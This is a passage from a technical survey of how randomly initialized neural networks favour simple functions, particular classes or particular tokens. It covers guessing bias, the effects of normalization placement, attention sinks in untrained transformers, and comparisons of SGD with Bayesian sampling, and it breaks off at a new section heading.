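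The reasoning behind the limit resembles the design of Morse code, which gives the common letter E a single dot. Someone who knows the architecture and the weight distribution could in principle calculate the probability of every function and give the likely ones short code words. A function with probability P(f) needs a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The code word and a description of the network together identify the function, so their combined length is an upper limit on its complexity. For example, a function with probability 1/1,000 has a description only about 10 bits longer than that of the network. If the network is easy to describe, a complex function must therefore have a low probability.

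The argument applies only to maps that meet several conditions. The map must have a short description compared with its typical outputs, which rules out the large random matrix in Dingle's counterexample. It must be nonlinear and have many possible outputs, with many more inputs than outputs. It also must not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, like the digits of π, which are simple but score as complex when measured by compression. Neural networks clearly meet most of these conditions. They meet the first because "fill in the weights and evaluate the network on every input" is a short instruction, while a typical function on n bits takes 2ⁿ bits to write down. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the condition on pseudorandom outputs the least understood. Their main evidence that networks meet it is that they found no function with both high probability and high Lempel-Ziv complexity.

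But the limit does not prove that a map is biased, since a network that gave each of the 2¹²⁸ functions the same probability would also satisfy it. It is only an upper bound, so a simple function's probability can be far below it. Mingard and Skalse's group add that the proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity when that complexity is large. Researchers don't fully understand why the limit works so well with compression scores on short strings. The limit also predicts that P(f) depends mostly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it may miss differences between architectures.

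### A bias that can be proved

For a single unit without a threshold term, the bias provably exists. Mingard and Skalse proved that, with n inputs, every count of 1s in its outputs from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 is equally likely. With seven inputs, the counts 0, 1 and 127 therefore have a combined probability of 3/128, or 2.3%. The functions with these counts are "always 0", "this input is 1 and all the others are 0", and "at least one input is 1". Each can be written with at most six "and"s or "or"s, which is true of fewer than one in 10²³ of all functions on seven bits.

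Even among functions with the same number of 1s, simpler functions tend to be more probable. When Mingard and Skalse's group sampled such units, the seven most probable functions with exactly 64 1s were those that copy a single input. Functions with 47 1s are all more complex, and even the most probable of them were less probable than those seven. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve weakened this preference for simplicity, but every count of 1s remained equally likely.

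Adding layers strengthens the bias towards constant functions. The same group proved that, in infinitely wide ReLU networks without threshold terms, an extra layer never makes the expected split between 0s and 1s more even, and makes it less even whenever some pair of inputs is not fully correlated. This follows from the rising correlations described above. As networks get deeper, the probabilities of "always 0" and "always 1" each approach 1/2. Large threshold terms have the same effect.

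The group found one exception to the preference for lopsided functions. If the bits are coded as −1 and +1, a single unit without a threshold term always gives opposite labels to an input and the same input with every sign flipped, so exactly half of its outputs are 1s. The preference returns as ReLU layers are added.

### Complex functions are far more numerous

A simple function can be much more probable than any other single function and still rarely appear in a random sample, if there are enough other functions. There are about 2^K bit strings of complexity K, because each extra bit of description doubles the number of strings that can be described. This counting argument applies to ideal compression, and it is hard to check for a practical measure like Lempel-Ziv because nearly all randomly chosen strings are complex.

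In *Beyond Typical Strings*, Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) reached the simple strings with random walks that flip one bit at a time and reject any flip that raises the complexity above a ceiling. They measured the fraction of strings under each of a series of ceilings that also fell under the next lower one, then multiplied these fractions together to get the size of even the rarest classes. The number of strings grew roughly as 2^K for lengths from 64 to 640 bits, which includes the 128 bits of a seven-input function.

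Let P(f) be the probability that a random network computes a particular function f, and let P(K) be the probability that it computes any function of complexity K. P(K) equals the number of functions of complexity K multiplied by their average probability. That number grows as 2^K, so if P(f) falls as 2^(−K), P(K) is the same at every level of complexity. If P(f) falls more slowly, as 2^(−αK) with α below 1, complex functions are more probable as a group, even though each one is less probable than any simple function.

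A simplified calculation shows how much the slope α matters. It assumes that there are exactly 2^K functions at each complexity K from 0 to 127, and that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK). The target function has complexity 30, slightly more than a function that copies one input, and the training set contains 64 of the 128 inputs. The calculation treats every other function as if it matched each training label with probability 1/2, so a fraction 2⁻⁶⁴ of them fit all the labels by chance. The last column compares the probability of the target with the combined probability of the functions that fit by chance.

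| Slope α | Simplest function compared with one of the most complex | Odds of the target against all wrong functions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10³⁸ times as probable | 130 million to 1 in favour |
| 0.8 | 4 × 10³⁰ times | 3,000 to 1 in favour |
| 0.65 | 7 × 10²⁴ times | 4 or 5 to 1 against |
| 0.5 | 10¹⁹ times | 80,000 to 1 against |
| 0 | equally probable | 2 × 10¹⁹ to 1 against |

At a slope of 0.5, the simplest function is still 10¹⁹ times as likely under the prior as any one of the most complex functions, but a random network that fits the training set almost certainly computes the wrong function. The calculation leaves out functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs, so real error rates would change more gradually than these odds.

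### Two weight scales

Mingard and Rees's group tested this reasoning with tanh networks. Larger starting weights move these networks into the chaotic regime, which weakens their simplicity bias. The networks had seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units. The group drew the weights 100 million times at each of several standard deviations from 1 to 8.

At scale 1, P(K) was nearly flat, as it should be if P(f) falls roughly as 2^(−K). At scale 8, it was heavily skewed towards complex functions, but the group estimates that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, close to the table's row for α = 0.65. Sampling could not measure this ratio directly because, if the estimate is right, any one of these simple functions would appear about once in 30 trillion draws.

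The group then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fitted every example, starting from 1,000 random draws for each target. They used a variant of SGD that returns more often to examples the network gets wrong. On simple targets, networks that started at scale 8 made many more errors on the other 64 inputs than networks that started at scale 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. The function that training found most often at scale 1 was typically simpler than the target, while the functions it found at scale 8 were typically more complex.

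In another test, the group discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. Raising this cut-off beyond the target's complexity barely affected the scale-1 networks, because they rarely find complex solutions. For a learner that is equally likely to pick any function that fits the data, the error grew in proportion to the cut-off. Having many complex functions available therefore does little harm if the prior favors simple ones strongly enough.

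Changing the weight scale changes the prior, but it also affects how training proceeds, so the poor results at scale 8 could come partly from the training. The group's main answer is a calculation with Gaussian processes for a similar task, which involves no training and gave closely matching results. They were unable to make the bias much stronger than it is at scale 1, so their experiments show the harm from too weak a preference for simplicity, but the harm from too strong a preference is still mostly a matter of theory.

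### From bit strings to images

Tests with images use a fixed sample of inputs and a different measure of complexity, the critical sample ratio, which is the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label. Valle Pérez and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, labelled them with 250 randomly drawn convolutional networks, and estimated the probability of each labelling with the matching Gaussian process. The more probable labellings were simpler, with lower ratios.

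That test covers only labellings that random networks happened to produce. The researchers also sorted the classes of 10,000 images into two groups and estimated the prior probability of the true labels. As they replaced more of the labels with random ones, the probability fell by many orders of magnitude. This is better evidence that the prior suits real data, because the true labels come from the world and not from a random network.

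Mingard and Rees's group repeated their weight-scale experiment on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with fully connected tanh networks. Larger starting weights and more layers each increased errors. On the digits, random networks' labellings had much higher critical sample ratios at weight scale 2 than at scale 1. When the group replaced a quarter or half of the training labels with random ones, the advantage of the smaller scale shrank, as it had for complex targets on bit strings. These systems are too large for the full calculation that the seven-input task allows, so the argument rests on the resemblance between the two sets of results.

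### Architectures that prefer complexity

Scale 8 is an unusual setting, but Teney and colleagues argue that there is no general rule of simplicity for it to break. On their account, every architecture is biased toward a particular level of complexity, and that level happens to be low for the popular ones.

They mostly studied networks with two continuous inputs and one output, so each function can be drawn as a greyscale picture in which brightness shows the output. One of their measures breaks the picture into waves and takes the average frequency, which is high for fine ripples and low for gradual shading. They also used a similar measure based on polynomials and another based on Lempel-Ziv compression, and the three agreed closely.

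Random ReLU networks produced smooth pictures at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for all the activation functions. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard mean and variance, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. The width of the networks had no effect on complexity.

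The group also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its adjustable numbers are the strengths and offsets of a fixed set of waves, and random values produce pictures that look like static. Gradient descent can train it, but the group found it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity.

A preference for complexity can be useful when the target is complex. In one task the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the correct label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label change more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks fit the training data in all three versions but generalized only with the divisor 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the group had tuned a multiplier applied before each activation. The best multiplier was larger for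 the harder versions, as expected if a larger multiplier makes networks prefer more complex functions. Networks with some activation functions failed whatever the multiplier, so matching the complexity of the target isn't enough.

The same multiplier affected which of two cues a network used. The training images showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and either cue was enough to predict the label. With small multipliers, the networks relied on the colour, the simpler cue. They did best on the digit at an intermediate multiplier and worse at larger ones. A designer might therefore be able to discourage a shortcut by adjusting the multiplier instead of the training data, though the researchers here knew in advance which cue was the shortcut.

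Two of these findings are compatible with the results on bit strings, despite seeming to conflict with them, because "simple" means something different in each experiment. Teney and colleagues report that virtually all random ReLU networks compute simple functions, whereas a flat P(K) means that random networks are spread over the whole range of complexity. The likely reason for the difference is the choice of inputs. Seven-bit strings are only the corners of a cube, and a function that varies smoothly across the cube can still give an irregular list of labels at its corners. Teney's group also find that depth has no effect on ReLU networks, while Mingard and Skalse's group prove that it pushes them towards constant functions. The frequency measure ignores the constant part of a function, so it cannot detect this effect.

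### Untrained language models

Language models generate text one token at a time, even before training, so researchers can measure the complexity of what an untrained model produces. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is small by current standards. They drew fresh weights for each sequence and limited the output to ten binary digits. They scored complexity as the length of the shortest block that gives the sequence when repeated, so 0000000000 scores 1 and 0101010101 scores 2. The probability of a sequence fell exponentially with this score. The bias toward repetitive sequences was even stronger in trained versions of GPT-2.

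The group also generated 100,000 sequences of length 100 from untrained models, from trained models and from coin flips. Sequences from both kinds of model were simpler on average than the coin flips. The difference was highly statistically significant, but with so many samples even a tiny difference would be, so this is weak evidence that the effect is large.

Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained GPT-2 models, always choosing the most likely next token. The standard design produced relatively simple sequences. Changing the activation function to ReLU made them simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex, much as in the small networks. These differences were larger in deeper models. This suggests that transformers get their preference for simplicity from the same components as the small networks, although the group could not explain the shape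 of some of the curves relating complexity to activation size.

Untrained networks could produce repetitive output because they favor one token, even if they have no general preference for patterns. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that untrained transformers tend to predict the same token whatever the input. Suppose each draw of the weights gives the model a fixed probability of producing a 1, regardless of the preceding symbols, and all values of this probability are equally likely. The sequence 0000000000 then has a probability of 1/11, about 93 times its probability under coin flips. But 0101010101 has a probability of 1/2,772, less than half its probability under coin flips and the same as that of any irregular sequence with five 1s. Comparing sequences with equal numbers of 1s would separate a general preference for patterns from a preference for one token. Such comparisons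 found a preference for patterns in seven-input networks.

Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, a larger trained model, using a richer notion of simplicity. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence of numbers fell exponentially with the length of the shortest arithmetic expression that generates the sequence, and fell more steeply in larger versions of the model. But GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of orderly text, which could entirely explain its preference for simple sequences.

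### Pairs, averages and typical networks

The experiments support the claim that random networks favour simple functions on average, meaning that the mean probability of functions at a given complexity falls steeply as complexity rises. However, a simpler function is not always more probable than a more complex one. Parity, for example, is less probable than many functions with longer descriptions.

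Even so, a typical random network does not compute a simple function. If P(K) is flat, a random network is about as likely to compute a function near the top of the complexity range as one near the bottom. Its function is simple only compared with one drawn uniformly from all 2¹²⁸ possible functions, which would almost always be close to the maximum complexity. When the data are simple, trained networks end up with simple functions because the training examples rule out nearly all of the complex candidates, and a steep prior gives the remaining complex ones little combined probability.

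Sampling is also better at detecting complex functions that are common than simple functions that are rare. A common complex function would show up quickly, and none has in these experiments on standard networks. But sampling can't reveal how many simple functions are very rare, because those never show up. Researchers know that parity is one because they can calculate its probability. There could be many other simple functions that networks almost never compute, so an argument that a particular function is likely because it is simple has to rule out that it is one of these.

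The choice of complexity measure matters more for individual functions than for the overall trend. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same trend using the length of the shortest logical formula and two measures of how often the output changes when input bits flip. The measures were correlated but did not all capture the same regularities. Trained networks also did better than chance on some functions with the highest possible Lempel-Ziv score, so they apparently used regularities that this score does not capture.

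Agreement between measures on ordinary samples can also be misleading, because the measures may still disagree about simple strings. Erturk and colleagues explain that nearly all strings that are complex by one measure are complex by another, since complex strings are so numerous. When they sampled simple strings separately, they found differences between standard measures that ordinary random sampling would practically never reveal.

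The small number of inputs is a harder limitation to overcome. With seven-bit inputs, a function can be written out as a complete list of 128 outputs, and the complexity scores run from 7 to somewhere above 100. Nobody can list all the inputs of a language model, and the functions of interest might take thousands or millions of bits to describe. If P(f) still fell as 2^(−K), a 20-bit difference in complexity between two such functions would make the simpler one about a million times as probable. No available compressor can measure complexity that accurately, and changing the programming language used to define K could shift the difference by more than 20 bits.

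## Which classes and tokens untrained networks favour

Deep ReLU networks with random weights tend towards constant functions, so each draw of the weights favours a particular answer. Simplicity doesn't determine which one, because "always 0" and "always 1" are equally simple. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024, *Initial Guessing Bias*) called this tendency initial guessing bias and demonstrated it with CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs. Their untrained convolutional networks contained pooling layers, which merge each group of neighbouring signals into one. With tanh activations and average pooling, most draws split the photographs roughly in half. With ReLU activations and max pooling, which keeps only the largest signal in each group, most draws put nearly all the photographs in one class. The favoured class was "cat" for some draws and "dog" for others.

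### Differences between draws and differences between inputs

A classifier of this kind has one output unit per class and picks the class with the largest output. For one draw of the weights, a unit's outputs on many inputs form a bell curve around some centre. Another draw gives the same unit a different centre. Francazi and colleagues measure the bias with the ratio

γ = (variance of the centres between draws) / (variance of the outputs between inputs, for one draw)

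If γ is small, the bell curves of two classes almost coincide, and the network assigns about half of the inputs to each class. If γ is large, one curve is centred at much higher values than the other, and the network assigns almost every input to the same class. Averaging over random draws of the weights hides this effect, because each class is favoured in half of the draws.

A network with a single output, which classifies by sign, makes the calculation easy. Suppose its outputs on any two inputs have correlation ρ. Each output is then a sum of two parts:

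z = √ρ · u + √(1 − ρ) · ε

Both u and ε follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A network has one value of u for all inputs, while ε takes a new value for each input. The output is positive when ε is larger than −u·√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), so the share of inputs in the positive class is

share = Φ(u · √(ρ/(1 − ρ)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a bell-curve variable falls below x. At ρ = 0, the share is Φ(0), or one half, for every network. At ρ = 0.5, it is Φ(u), which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.9, it is Φ(3u), and about two thirds of networks put more than 90% of inputs in one class.

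The fraction ρ/(1 − ρ) is γ. Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Meets Trainability*, prove that this relation holds for very wide networks on random inputs, whatever the architecture. The correlations that the ReLU rule gives for uncorrelated inputs therefore also determine how lopsided ReLU classifiers are:

| Hidden ReLU layers | Correlation ρ | Median share of the larger class | Networks with over 90% of inputs in one class |
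|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | none |
| 1 | 0.318 | 68% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.494 | 75% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.605 | 80% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 96% | 62% |

### What creates the bias and what amplifies it

Francazi and colleagues prove that, in networks with one wide hidden layer, guessing bias appears if the hidden units' signals, after activation and pooling, have a nonzero average over the inputs. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so its average is positive. The output weights turn these positive averages into an offset that is random but the same for every input. A tanh unit's output is negative as often as it is positive when the inputs are centred on zero, so it adds no offset. Shifting the ReLU curve down by the right amount removes the bias.

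Max pooling raises the average further, because the largest of several signals tends to be high. As the pooling groups grow, γ increases without limit, even with one hidden layer. Adding depth to a ReLU network also increases γ without limit. But depth can only amplify an existing bias, so a linear network with centred inputs stays unbiased at any depth.

Preprocessing can create the bias even when the architecture doesn't. Suppose pixel values are random numbers between 0 and 1 rather than centred on zero. Two such images have in common only that all their pixels are positive, but that is enough to give a random linear classifier's outputs on them a correlation of 0.75. By the formula above, about 46% of random linear classifiers would put over 90% of the images in one class. Subtracting the average pixel value beforehand would reduce that 46% to zero.

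The theorems assume random inputs with no structure. Photographs resemble one another, which makes the outputs more alike, and the group found stronger bias on real data. They also found bias in a pretrained image model after they replaced its final layers with random ones, and the bias was stronger when the replacement was deeper. Guessing bias can therefore return when someone adds an untrained part to a trained model.

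### Where the normalization goes

Most modern networks contain normalization layers, and their position relative to the activation function matters a good deal. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds in ReLU networks. Batch normalization adjusts each unit's signals to mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of inputs. Layer normalization instead normalizes across all the units in a layer, separately for each input.

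| | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | moderate bias, the same at any depth | nearly even split |
| Layer normalization | bias grows with depth | nearly even split |

The condition on averages explains the pattern. When placed after ReLU, either kind of normalization subtracts the positive average that ReLU creates. Batch normalization before ReLU removes the offset built up by earlier layers, but the next ReLU creates a new one. The correlation therefore returns to about 0.318 at every layer, and a deep network is no more biased than one with a single hidden layer. Layer normalization before ReLU has much less effect because the offsets in an untrained network differ from unit to unit and average out to zero across the layer, so subtracting the layer's average leaves them in place.

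For the same reason, layer normalization is equivalent at initialization to RMSNorm, a version that takes less compute because it doesn't subtract the mean. Language models such as Meta's LLaMA series use RMSNorm.

On CIFAR-10, the distribution of splits closely matched the one for random inputs. The match was weaker for handwritten digits, whose pixels vary little from image to image, but moving normalization before the activation still increased the bias. The group also trained two versions of a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, one with batch normalization before the activation, as is usual, and one with it after. The second version started out more balanced and learned faster. It kept its advantage on test images even where the training curves later met. However, moving normalization affects more than the initial split, so the bias may not fully explain the difference.

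### How quickly training removes the bias

If a classifier puts 95% of inputs in one of two equally common classes, its accuracy is at most 55%. Training therefore has to remove most of this bias before accuracy can rise much. In experiments that changed only the preprocessing, Francazi and colleagues found that more biased networks took longer to become balanced.

Bassi and colleagues found that networks learned fastest from a biased start, whereas another paper suggested that a neutral start is best. They trained 100-layer tanh networks to sort pictures of clothing into two groups, varying the scale of the starting weights. The networks that learned fastest were near the boundary between the ordered and chaotic regimes and began by assigning almost everything to one class. Neutral networks, deep in the chaotic regime, did poorly.

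The explanation lies in the gradients, which SGD uses to update the weights. In the ordered regime they shrink from layer to layer, so the early layers barely learn and the bias persists. In the chaotic regime they grow out of control. At the boundary between the two they stay stable, and training quickly removes the bias. Because changing the weight scale alters both the bias and the gradients, comparing scales cannot isolate the effect of the bias. It does show that a strong initial preference need not hinder training, at least in networks without normalization. Residual networks are less informative here because their gradients stay stable over a wide range of settings.

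A cleaner test keeps the architecture and weight distribution fixed and compares seeds. The normalization study did this by sorting randomly initialized networks into neutral and biased groups before training them. The groups differed in how long they took to converge. Early in training, the biased networks were much more accurate on the favoured class than on the other, much as if the training data had contained too many examples of it. An engineer who compares settings after short runs could therefore pick the setting that does best on an arbitrary class.

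The loss function also affects how training corrects the bias. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, started from a 50-layer residual network that gave one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes an average probability near 1 and the other nine almost none. They trained it with three losses, each a function of the probability p that the network gives to the correct class:

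- Cross-entropy, the standard choice, is −log p.
- Blurry loss is −p^0.7 · log p.
- Piecewise-zero loss equals cross-entropy when p is above 0.1 and is zero otherwise.

The last two losses are meant for data with labelling errors. If a trained network gives a label a very low probability, the label may well be wrong, so these losses reduce its influence. But in an untrained network, a low probability means only that the random weights favour another class.

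For an example with p = 0.001, cross-entropy pushes up the correct class's score with a gradient of 0.999, close to the maximum of 1. Piecewise-zero loss has no gradient. Blurry loss pushes that score down with a gradient of about 0.03, and continues to push it down until p exceeds 0.24.

With all three losses, the average probabilities moved towards 0.1 during the first pass through the data. Cross-entropy then raised accuracy on all the classes. Blurry loss did the same more slowly, which is surprising given the direction of its gradient. Pellegrino and colleagues suggest that examples with high p may help the other classes too. With piecewise-zero loss, the originally favoured class recovered its lead and kept perfect accuracy, while accuracy on the other nine stayed poor for all 20 passes. This result comes from a single architecture with an unusual loss, but it is a clear case of a random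 preference lasting through training because the examples that contradicted it did not contribute to the loss.

### Favourite tokens in untrained transformers

A language model is also a classifier, with a class for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. *Transformers Are Born Biased* tests such models for guessing bias. The researchers fed untrained transformers 10,000 sequences of tokens, each token chosen uniformly at random, and recorded which next token each model gave the highest probability. Because the sequences were random and the models untrained, any consistent preference had to come from the architecture and the random weights.

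The table gives the share of sequences whose top prediction was the most common one, for two seeds per model and sequences of 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 (12 layers) | 2.60% | 6.75% |
| GPT-2 design with 1.2 billion weights | 3.95% | 10.20% |
| Small LLaMA-2 (12 layers) | 0.06% | 0.09% |

If all tokens were equally likely, the most common one would appear about four or five times in 10,000 sequences, or 0.04% to 0.05%. In the GPT-2 models it appeared hundreds of times. Its share rose with sequence length for both seeds and both model sizes. For each seed, the share was higher in the larger model at every length.

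### A shared direction

A transformer represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. To predict the next token, it compares the final vector at the last position with a fixed vector for every token in the vocabulary. If the final vectors of unrelated sequences point in a similar direction, the model will often predict the token whose fixed vector is closest to that direction. In 100 randomly initialized models, the token closest to the average direction was the model's most frequent prediction 76% of the time.

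MLP layers and layer normalization together produce the shared direction. An MLP layer is a small fully connected network that processes each position separately. In GPT-2, it uses an activation function called GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. GELU responds differently to positive and negative signals, so it creates an offset common to all inputs, just as ReLU does in classifiers. For very small signals, though, GELU is almost a straight line. Layer normalization enlarges the signals from a typical size of about 0.011 to 0.55, where the asymmetry begins to matter.

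The other is attention. With random starting weights, the similarity scores between tokens are all close to zero, so attention takes a nearly equal average of the current position and all earlier ones. Averaging cancels what is particular to each token and keeps what they share. Suppose one ReLU layer has already given every pair of vectors a similarity of 1/π. Averaging T of them leaves the shared part at 1/π and divides the rest by T, so the averages of two unrelated sequences have a similarity of

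T / (T + π − 1)

For T = 128, the calculated similarity is 0.98, the same as the measured value. Replacing the averaging with a second ReLU layer would raise the similarity only to 0.49.

The researchers then removed one kind of layer at a time from a 12-layer model and measured the average similarity between the final vectors of different sequences. This similarity was 0.46 in the full model, 0.25 with MLP layers alone and about 0.0001 (indistinguishable from zero) with attention alone, which also produced no favourite tokens. Attention only amplifies an existing shared direction, much as depth amplifies guessing bias in classifiers.

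A similarity of 0.46 is enough to make one token very common when the vocabulary is large. In a two-class network, it would typically give a split of about 73 to 27, but among 50,000 tokens, some token is bound to have an unusually large offset. The largest of 50,000 draws from a standard bell curve is typically about 4.2, so the token with the largest offset starts with an advantage of √0.46 × 4.2, or about 2.9. On any one input, the best score among the other tokens is around 4.2. The input-dependent part of the favoured token's score is large enough to beat that about 4% of the time. This rough estimate is about 2,000 times the token's fair share and falls within the range measured for the small GPT-2 models.

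### How general the token preference is

The LLaMA-style models are the main reason for caution. Their results are statistically significant, but the effect is tiny: the most common token appeared six to nine times in 10,000, where chance would give four or five. *Transformers Are Born Biased* counts these models as evidence that the preference is robust across architectures, but the most common token differed in each of the six LLaMA settings, even when only sequence length changed. The 1.2-billion-weight GPT-2 models kept the same most common token at all three lengths. The small GPT-2 model did so with one seed, but with the other its most common token changed at each length.

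The difference probably comes from LLaMA's MLP layers, which multiply the activation's output by a second weighted sum of the same input. With random weights, this sum is negative about as often as it is positive, so the product averages to nearly zero and, by the condition for classifiers, should create almost no shared offset. However, the two designs also differ in other ways, such as the GPT-2 models using the same vectors to read and predict tokens while the LLaMA models use separate sets. If the multiplication is the cause, the GPT-2 figures overstate the initial preference in the many recent models that use it.

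Random tokens exclude any effect of meaning, but they also differ from real text. Ordinary sentences share many common words, which would make the final vectors more alike and might strengthen the preference. The percentages therefore describe how a model responds to random tokens, not what it would predict after an English sentence.

### Attention sinks

Another consequence of averaging by attention may explain why many attention heads in trained language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

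In the usual design, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first position therefore averages over one token, the second over two, and so on. If the vectors are independent with variance σ², the average at position i has variance σ²/i, so the variance at position 100 is a hundredth of that at position 1. Measurements in an untrained attention layer matched this formula almost exactly. *Transformers Are Born Biased* proposes that the first token stands out from the start and that training then turns it into an attention sink.

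To test this, the researchers trained small LLaMA-style models with a correction that equalized the variance across positions. One version multiplied the attention output at position i by √i, and the other by √(i/T), where T is the maximum length. They counted a head as a sink head if the first token received more than a quarter of its attention on average. Sink heads were common in the uncorrected model, less common with the first correction and almost absent with the second. The corrections had little effect on how well the models predicted text, and each improved the result on one of two test sets.

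But the corrections stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment tests the architecture more than the starting weights. The second correction also shrinks the first token's attention output to about 2% of its normal size when T is 2,048, and this shrinkage might discourage a sink for reasons other than equal variance.

In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), including two of the same researchers, looked for the mechanism behind attention sinks in Llama-2-7B, a trained model. When they prevented a later token from attending to anything before it, that token became a new sink. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output had the same effect, but just making the output larger did not. They traced the process to a few MLP units with exceptionally large weights, which respond strongly to the first token and concentrate its vector in a few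 dimensions. Random initialization would not produce such outliers, so training must have created them. The difference between positions at initialization is therefore at most the first part of the explanation.

Training also affects where sinks appear. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that moving the token that normally marks the start of a text to position 16 in Llama-2-7B raised the sink score there from almost zero to 0.76, while the first position, now holding an ordinary token, stayed at 0.92. A model has to learn to treat the marker as special, since nothing about its random starting vector sets it apart. In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), a fixed token near the beginning of the training sequences drew the sink away from the first position, but not when the token came more than about 16 places in.

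Another possible explanation for why sinks are useful to a model is that a head's attention has to add up to 100%, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere. Li and colleagues confirmed that sinks largely disappear in models trained without this constraint, but they attribute the result to variance, because the constraint also turns attention into averaging.

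### The choice of favourite

Attention sinks favour the first position with every seed, because the architecture gives that position no others to average over, but the favourite token changes with the seed. In the 1.2-billion-weight GPT-2 design, it was token 23,062 with one seed and token 20,694 with the other, although both models used the same vectors for the vocabulary.

Averaged over seeds, ordinary untrained classifiers favour no class, though each individual network may strongly favour some. The weights leading to each output unit come from the same distribution, so swapping the weights of the "cat" and "dog" units gives an equally probable network with the opposite preference. The labels have no effect on the untrained network either, since swapping the words "cat" and "dog" changes none of its weights. A token's number is just as arbitrary before training, because nothing in the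 network connects it with the word it stands for.

The architecture, weight distribution and preprocessing determine whether an untrained network strongly favours one class or token, but the random seed determines which one. If any trace of that preference lasts through training, it comes from the random initial weights, not from what the class or token means. Predicting that random initialization favours a particular behaviour across seeds would require an asymmetry that remains after the outputs are relabelled, such as a difference in simplicity.

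## Whether training picks the functions that random sampling would pick

Random networks favour simple functions with every seed, but the networks people use are trained. SGD may reach some functions much more or much less often than their share of weight space would suggest, so the function prior matters for trained models only if training roughly follows it.

The two-input unit from the first example shows how training can depart from the prior. Its one training example maps (1,1) to 1. Random sampling then gives "x₁ or x₂" a probability of 1/2, and "copy x₁" and "copy x₂" 1/4 each. Gradient training raises both weights equally, because both inputs are 1. In half of all draws, w₁ + w₂ starts out positive and the unit fits the example without training. In the other half, the unit first fits the example when the sum has just passed zero. At that point one weight is positive and the other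 is negative and almost as large, so the unit copies one of its inputs. If training continues with cross-entropy, a loss that never reaches zero, both weights eventually become positive.

| Method | "x₁ or x₂" | "copy x₁" | "copy x₂" | Chance of a 1 on (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Gradient training, stopped at the first fit | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| Gradient training, continued indefinitely | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

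All three rows have the same prior, yet training produces "x₁ or x₂" either half or twice as often as sampling does, depending on when training stops. Nobody can do this calculation by hand for a realistic network, so researchers have compared the two procedures experimentally.

### SGD as approximate Bayesian sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated two probabilities for the same functions. P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that SGD, starting from random weights, arrives at the function f after training on the set S. P_B(f | S) is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a random network computes f given that it fits S. If the two are close, most of the inductive bias comes from the prior rather than from SGD.

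In the main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits using 10,000 training images. The group identified a function by its labels on 100 test images, so 2¹⁰⁰ functions (about 10³⁰) fit the training set. To estimate P_SGD, they trained the network a million times from fresh random weights, stopped each run after the first pass through the data with no training errors, and counted how often each list of labels appeared.

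Drawing random networks until one fit 10,000 images would be infeasible, so they estimated P_B with the NNGP, the infinite-width limit of random networks. Its posterior has an exact formula if the labels are treated as numerical targets of −1 and +1. They drew a million sets of test outputs from this posterior and used the sign of each output as its label.

The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample. For the shared functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten, a small difference given that the average posterior probability was 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

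Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. Adding max pooling to a convolutional network raised the probability of the best common function under both training and random sampling. The correlation also tightened as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

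The match on 913 functions is good evidence that the same images are hard for SGD and random sampling, but it does not amount to 913 separate confirmations. The group found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so a function's probability is close to a product of one factor per image. Suppose only two images are hard, and a procedure gets the first wrong 20% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The four possible functions then have probabilities of 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. Two procedures with similar error rates on the same few hard images will therefore give similar probabilities for hundreds of functions.

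The comparison also covers only common functions. The group calculated posterior probabilities for functions with many test errors and found that these probabilities fell exponentially as the number of errors rose. SGD never produced such functions, so the claim that their probability under SGD falls the same way is a conjecture. Larger test sets are also impractical, because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of training runs needed.

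### Where the match weakens

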